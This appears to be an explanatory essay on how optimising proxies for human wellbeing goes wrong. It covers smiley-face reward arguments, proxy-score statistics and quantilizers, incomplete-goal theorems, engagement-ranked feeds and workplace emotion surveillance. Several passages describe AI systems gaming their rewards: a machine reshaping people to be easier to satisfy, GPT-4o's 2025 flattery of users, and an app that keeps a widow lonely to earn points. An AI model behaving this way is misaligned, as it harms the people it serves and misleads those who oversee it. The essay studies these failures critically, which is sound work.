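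In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky later asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory, since it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that the difficulty affects supervised learning in general. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular faces, so nobody labels one "not a smile". By the time it can make them, people's frowns are a tiny part of its input.

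Yudkowsky develops the argument in *Magical Categories* with a small dataset. Suppose the positive training examples are three smiles, and the negative ones are some frowns, cats, a boat and a car. "A smile on a living person" fits these examples, and so does "anything shaped like a smile". The two rules give different results only for cases outside the training data. Even for black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, there are 2^65,536 possible images, and the number of ways to sort them into two groups is 2 raised to that number. No realistic set of examples could rule out all the wrong ways, so the outcome depends on how the program generalises.

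Testing on unseen examples doesn't remove the problem if they come from the same source as the training examples. Yudkowsky retells a story, which may not be true, about an army program that learned to spot camouflaged tanks. It passed a test on 100 new photographs and then failed completely at the Pentagon. The researchers had taken all their tank photographs on cloudy days, so the program had learned to recognise clouds.

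Hibbard was right that machines can learn to recognise the difference between a face and a drawing of one. Learning programs don't choose at random among all the rules that fit their data, and modern image models can make this distinction. But recognising the difference doesn't change what a system is rewarded for. A shop assistant who practises smiling in a mirror to get a better mark from "Mr Smile" knows that she is not getting happier. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a machine with a flawless concept of a human smile could still force real human faces into permanent smiles.

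Hibbard had revised his plan in 2004. As he explained in an email, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), the machine would keep updating its model of happiness, and people's agreement would reinforce the updates. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine could manufacture things that agreed with it. When another critic suggested that it might leave people's pleasure centres switched on, Hibbard (2006) distinguished hedonic happiness, which is about pleasure, from eudaimonic happiness, which is closer to living well.

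Hibbard (2012) conceded a different mistake in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. He wrote that a machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify the people to make them easier to satisfy. He thought this made the argument about smiley faces moot.

This failure is more interesting for a theory of wellbeing because it can occur without any measurement error. The machine could persuade the widow to expect nothing from life except meals and television. If she then honestly rated her life at 9, the measurement would be correct. On the life satisfaction view of happiness, she would be happier, though most people would think something had gone badly wrong. Better recognition can't prevent a system from producing real satisfaction in the wrong way, although it can help with false smiles.

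### When a score of 10 means 2

Signals can also mislead without any super-intelligent machine. Suppose a video app gives each video a score y, which is the sum of two parts:

y = w + u

Here w is how much the video would improve the viewer's week, and u is everything else that makes her keep watching, such as suspense. Assume that the two parts are unrelated, that both follow bell curves centred on zero, and that w has a standard deviation of 1 and u of 2. The expected benefit of a video with a given score is then

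E[w | y] = y × 1² / (1² + 2²) = y / 5

A video that scores 10 has an expected benefit of only 2. The other 8 points are suspense or something like it, because very high scores come mostly from whichever part of the score varies more.

The signal has a correlation of about 0.45 with the benefit, so videos with higher scores are better on average. If the app picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 videos, the viewer can expect a benefit of about 1.4. She could expect about 3.2 if the app could measure w directly, so using the signal loses more than half of the possible gain but does no harm.

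Combining several signals helps, but it helps less when their errors have a common cause, as errors in signals of wellbeing often do. Someone who puts on a cheerful manner, for example, changes her face, her voice and her answers to a questionnaire all at once. If each signal alone captures 20 per cent of the variance in w, the average of four captures 50 per cent when their errors are unrelated. If half of the error variance is shared, the average of four captures only 29 per cent, and however many signals are averaged, the figure cannot exceed 33 per cent.

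The bell curve for u is also a generous assumption. Suppose one video in 1,000 is engineered to be irresistible, and that for these videos u has a standard deviation of 20 instead of 2. Some of them fail completely and others are extremely hard to stop watching. The expected benefit becomes:

| Score | All videos ordinary | One in 1,000 engineered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.65 |
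| 15 | 3.0 | 0.04 |

Almost every video with a score of 5 is ordinary and the two columns match, but almost every video with a score of 15 is engineered. If an app had data only on scores up to 5, nothing in that data would show that higher scores were worse. A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. If u is heavy-tailed enough, the expected benefit falls back towards zero as the score rises.

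One response is to stop choosing the highest-scoring option. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from a top fraction of the options. If the app in the table has a million videos, the top-scoring video is almost certainly an engineered one, with an expected benefit of about 0.16. A random choice from the top 1 per cent has an expected benefit of about 1.15.

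This caution reduces the gain when the signal is sound. If every video were ordinary, the top scorer would be worth about 2.2 and the random choice about 1.2. Quantilizers also make bad options rarer without removing them. Choosing at random from the top 1 per cent can make any single option up to 100 times as likely to be picked as choosing at random from the whole collection, so the method is safe only if terrible options are very rare to begin with.

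### What the goal leaves out

In these examples u is unrelated to wellbeing, so on average the app can do no worse than offer an ordinary video. The app can do worse if raising the score takes away something the viewer needs, such as sleep.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and a machine whose goal includes only some of them. The features compete for a limited resource. In the paper's example, the designer of a recommender system values the sum of four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's wellbeing. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the model caps the sum of the four features' squares at 100.

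Revenue is easy to measure and wellbeing is extremely hard, so the designer's goal for the machine includes only revenue and the quality of engagement. The following numbers fit their rules, assuming that no feature can fall below zero:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Machine's goal | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
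| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The machine does some good at first, because the site earned almost nothing before. It then keeps improving its own metrics by taking attention away from diversity and wellbeing. A company that evaluated the project halfway through would have considered it a success and continued.

The harm is limited here because diversity and wellbeing stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions it has no limit. However low a level of true value someone names, complete optimisation of an incomplete goal will eventually push the true value below it. The theorem requires that:

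- the person always prefers more of each feature, and more of any feature uses up some of the shared resource;
- the goal leaves out at least one feature and never changes;
- the machine pushes the goal as high as it can go;
- moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, as tends to happen when each further gain is worth less or costs more;
- at least one omitted feature can fall low enough.

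The first condition fits feeds fairly well, since an hour spent watching videos can't be spent with a sister. It fits other parts of wellbeing less well, since better sleep would probably improve the widow's mood, work and friendships together. The theorem allows for such gains and applies once they have run out. The third condition is the least realistic, because companies change their goals, users leave and regulators intervene, usually well before a machine has exhausted every way of raising its score.

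A goal can also be wrong without leaving anything out. According to Cross and colleagues, a 2026 review by Neth found the result insightful but objected that a goal might take account of every feature and still be too simple. Cross and colleagues study such goals, and in one of their models, a machine passes a test if its values match people's in nearly every possible state of the world. They show that if people regard no state as perfect, a machine that is wrong about a single state can pass and still be catastrophic.

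One example is a railway junction with two trains. People value letting both go straight at 0.9, turning only one at 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which, and turning both, which makes them crash, at 0. A machine could match these values in the first three states but value the crash at 1.0, so it would always choose the crash. This is a more exact version of Yudkowsky's worry about molecular smiley faces. The result shows only that such a machine could pass the test, not how likely training is to produce one.

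One of two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to prevent the machine from changing anything its goal leaves out. This works in their model, because any gain in the goal is then a real gain. In practice, someone would have to list everything that matters, and a video app cannot hold a viewer's friendships constant.

Another remedy is to keep revising the goal so that it includes whatever people care about most at the time, measured by how much value a feature adds for each unit of resource it uses. In the recommender example, whichever feature is lowest adds the most value per unit. The designer would start with revenue, then add diversity or wellbeing to the goal if either fell behind. This approach has been proved to produce steady improvement as long as the machine wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. But the designer has to notice that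 wellbeing has fallen, and wellbeing was left out in the first place because it was hard to measure.

### Feeds that follow clicks

Engagement is the most common stand-in for what people value online. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared it with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, about 800 Twitter users answered questions about two sets of tweets: those that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for them, and the latest ones from accounts they followed. Among political tweets, 62 per cent of those the ranking chose expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the latest ones. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46 per cent of the tweets the ranking chose and 38 per cent of the latest ones. Users didn't prefer the political tweets the ranking had chosen,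 and those tweets made them feel worse about the other side.

The researchers also tried ranking tweets by users' stated preferences. This reduced the anger and hostility but may also have shown people more posts they already agreed with. So asking people what they want corrects some of the errors of counting clicks but may introduce others.

Users' approval, like their clicks, can be a misleading signal of wellbeing. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered users too much. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened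 the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, the usual tests looked good and people in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

A widow who asks a chatbot whether she should stop speaking to her sister may give it a thumbs-up if it says yes. She is honestly reporting that the answer pleased her, but the rating is a poor guide to her wellbeing because she gives it before she has gone a month without speaking to her sister.

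Approval can still do damage when it is given only a small weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows why, using an example in which a machine gets a small reward for something that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. Suppose a companionship app gets 100 points when the widow makes a friend and 5 points for each day she chats with it and feels encouraged. If she makes a friend, she stops using the app for at least 40 days, so it averages at most 2.5 points a day over that time. The app scores higher by keeping her lonely and chatting every day, which averages 5 points.

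### Measuring wellbeing instead

A company could avoid these stand-ins by measuring users' wellbeing after it changes a product. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They paid some users to stop using one of the two platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, and compared them with users who stopped for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations in the six-week Facebook group and by 0.041 in the six-week Instagram group.

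These effects are real but small, so it is hard to use wellbeing as a guide to everyday changes. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, a simple trial needs about 4,400 people in each group. If a change to a feed's ranking has a tenth of the effect of leaving the platform, the trial needs about 440,000 per group. A large platform has that many users, but it would have to persuade them to answer questions about their mood, and those who agreed might not be typical.

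A further difficulty is that wellbeing changes slowly while AI systems go through fast cycles of optimisation, as van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Positive AI*. If a feed changes every week and the effects on wellbeing take six months to appear, the feed will have changed 26 times before anyone can judge the first change. Revising the goal works only if the system changes slowly enough for people to judge the effects, and here it changes much too fast. Van der Maden and colleagues also suggest looking beyond the ranking to features such as autoplay. One big change, such as removing autoplay, is much easier to test than hundreds of small ones.

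*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, yet a company that looked only at usage would have counted them among its most satisfied customers. The study didn't assign how much people used the chatbot, so loneliness may have led them to chat more.

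### Looking behind the click

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) argue that algorithms should try to infer the mental states behind people's behaviour instead of only predicting it. Recommender systems use predicted clicks as a guide to what people prefer, but people often click without thinking.

Suppose the widow can't sleep on 20 per cent of the occasions when she opens a news app. On those occasions she clicks on 80 per cent of the sad stories it offers, and on other occasions she clicks on 10 per cent. The probability that she was sleepless, given a click on a sad story, is

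(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 0.67

Suppose a reader often clicks on sad stories in the middle of the night. A program that only predicts clicks would learn to show her more of them at that hour. If the program instead used her clicks to infer her state, it would infer that she probably couldn't sleep, and might offer her something dull to help her fall asleep.

Inferring mental states is a better use of the same data, and psychologists know a good deal about why people act against their own wishes. But linking clicks to sleeplessness requires asking people or measuring their sleep. Inferring mental states also improves the signal without making it safe to maximise, because an app rewarded for users who seem rested will do well by finding whatever makes them seem rested, whether or not they are.

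In *Machine Love*, Joel Lehman (2023) objects to the economists' assumption that people's choices reveal what they truly want. Under that assumption, addiction is impossible by definition. Choices also tend to understate how highly people value personal growth, because they find it less comfortable than their habits.

Lehman illustrates the objection with a simulation called Maslow's gridworld, named after the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who ordered human needs from food and safety through belonging and esteem to fulfilling one's potential. A simulated person moves around a grid looking for squares that satisfy the lowest need not yet met. Each square has a salience, which is how attractive it looks, and a rate at which it satisfies the need. In the supportive version, squares that look more attractive also satisfy the need faster. The adversarial version adds squares that look like excellent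 sources of belonging but satisfy that need slowly.

Suppose the person needs 20 units of belonging. An ordinary square supplies 5 units a step, so the person stays for 4 steps and moves on. A more attractive square supplies only 1 unit a step, so the person stays for 20. Someone measuring engagement would conclude that the second square is five times as good. Meanwhile, the person's other needs go unmet, and hunger may force them to start again before they reach higher needs. Lehman hypothesizes that in the adversarial version, engagement rises at the expense of flourishing.

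The simulation can't show that real feeds do this, because its rules already assume that attractive things can be bad at meeting needs. It is useful as a clear example of choices that reflect attraction rather than need. Lehman claims only that Maslow's list gives a richer picture of people than their clicks do, not that it is literally true.

The "love" in Lehman's title is a practical skill, an idea taken from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm. It consists of caring for someone, being able and willing to respond to them, respecting their autonomy and aspirations, and coming to know them better. A machine can do this without feeling or imitating affection. Lehman thinks language models can begin to apply these principles because they are trained on so much of what people have written about psychology. Lehman also resists reducing flourishing to one metric.

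That refusal protects the idea from some of the failures above, but only as long as nobody turns the model's judgement into a score. If a company trained a feed to maximise a language model's rating of how much each user was growing, the feed would learn to show whatever the model rated highly, even if it didn't help users grow. The idea also risks paternalism. The widow may want to spend the winter watching quiz shows, and a program that kept nudging her towards self-actualisation would be following Maslow's aspirations instead of hers. A sensible check would be to ask her some weeks later whether she was glad of how she had spent the time. Her answer would come from memory, which can differ from how the evenings felt, but it would at least be her own judgement.

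### Performing for the software

People react to being measured, whether or not a machine is trying to change them. Ellen Cushing's *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance* (The Atlantic, 2026) describes software said to read workers' emotions. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* summarises the examples. The insurer MetLife monitors the pitch and tone of its call centre agents' voices. Burger King is trying out a headset chatbot that rates employees' friendliness, and the furniture maker Framery has tested office chairs that measure heart rate, breathing and nervousness. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are also interested in collecting data on how people feel at work, according to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), which cites patent records.

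Cushing worries most about a future in which the software works. Workers would then have a second job, "the work of making the emotion robot think that I'm sufficiently cheerful." This would take effort and could also ruin the measurement.

Suppose a fifth of a shop's assistants are grieving. They average 60 out of 100 for cheerfulness and the others average 80, so the overall average is 76. A caring manager could use the scores to see who might need time off. Then the shop starts paying a bonus for scores above 75. Only the grieving assistants have to do extra work, practising until they also score 80. The overall average has risen by 4 points, but nobody feels any better and the manager can no longer tell who is grieving.

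An employer that relies on a measure can also penalise behaviour it should want. The Decoder cites a 2022 New York Times investigation that found UnitedHealth marked down social workers for leaving their keyboards idle while talking to patients. Keyboard activity may once have been a reasonable sign that someone was working, but here social workers could score better by typing than by listening to a distressed patient.

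### Where sadness becomes a symptom

Measurement may also change what people regard as a normal feeling. ShiftAffect, a German project that began in 2026 under the medical ethicist Orsolya Friedrich at the University of Cologne, studies this for sadness, anxiety and pain. According to idw's *Can sadness be measured?* (2026), the project starts from the idea that when a system flags anxiety above a certain threshold as abnormal, it changes what counts as abnormal anxiety as well as how it is treated.

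An app might rate sadness from 0 to 100 and advise users who score above 60 to see a doctor. If widows' scores six weeks after their bereavement follow a bell curve with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 15, the app flags 37 per cent of them. If the developers lower the threshold to 50, it flags 63 per cent, so most of the widows are now classed as needing a doctor even though their sadness has not changed.

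A low threshold isn't necessarily a mistake, because it would catch more people with serious depression, and some widows would be relieved to learn that help exists. People also change diagnostic thresholds without machine learning. In 2013 American psychiatrists dropped a rule that had usually kept them from diagnosing major depression in the first two months after a bereavement. But they argued about that change in public for years, while a software company can change a threshold in an afternoon and may have a commercial reason to do so.

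ShiftAffect has about one million euros in funding until February 2029 and expects its first findings by the end of 2027. For now, the effect is a plausible concern with little evidence. Researchers could test for it by giving bereaved people the same app with randomly assigned thresholds and asking them after a few months whether they think their grief is normal.

### If every reading were right

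Alexandra Prégent, a philosopher at Leiden University, argues in *Emotional privacy* (2026) that emotion recognition would harm people even if it made no mistakes, because it would take away their control over the emotions they show. That control lets people decide how to present themselves, keep roles such as parent and employee apart, and take part in social rituals that hold groups together. She proposes a moral right to emotional privacy that would protect this control as well as data about their emotions.

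Universiteit Leiden's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026) describes a scenario in which a system flags a surgeon as emotionally unstable as she arrives to operate. She is going through a divorce and is worried about one of her children, but she has left these troubles at home and insists that she can do her job. Her employer has already stopped her from operating, so she has to explain her private life to get the decision reversed.

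Patients have a right to a surgeon who can concentrate, but the system has detected distress, not poor concentration, and many people work well while distressed. A test of steadiness or attention would protect patients better and reveal less about her marriage. Part of the problem here is the old mistake of using a feeling as a proxy for something else.

The other scenario is harder to answer this way. A government representative apologises in public after a fatal incident, and a system correctly reports that the speaker feels no sadness or regret. The public then discusses the missing feeling and ignores the apology. Prégent points out that police officers, doctors and politicians who often deal with traumatic events can't relive their emotions every time they speak. In an apology, speakers also acknowledge what happened, accept responsibility and explain what comes next. They can do all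 of this sincerely without feeling sad, so an accurate reading could leave the public with a worse understanding of the speaker.

Prégent accepts that the technology could help detect neurological disorders early and help some people recognise emotions. She also accepts that it may never become fully reliable, though she thinks her argument applies to any system that makes people's feelings much easier to read. Her argument also matters for law, because the European Union restricts the technology partly on the grounds that current systems are unreliable, and that reason would weaken if the systems improved.

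Hiding feelings also has drawbacks. A friend who could see the widow's relief might help her feel less guilty about it, but she would want to choose the friend and the moment. If a phone had correctly displayed her relief to everyone at the funeral, she would have had to defend the feeling before she had worked out what it meant.
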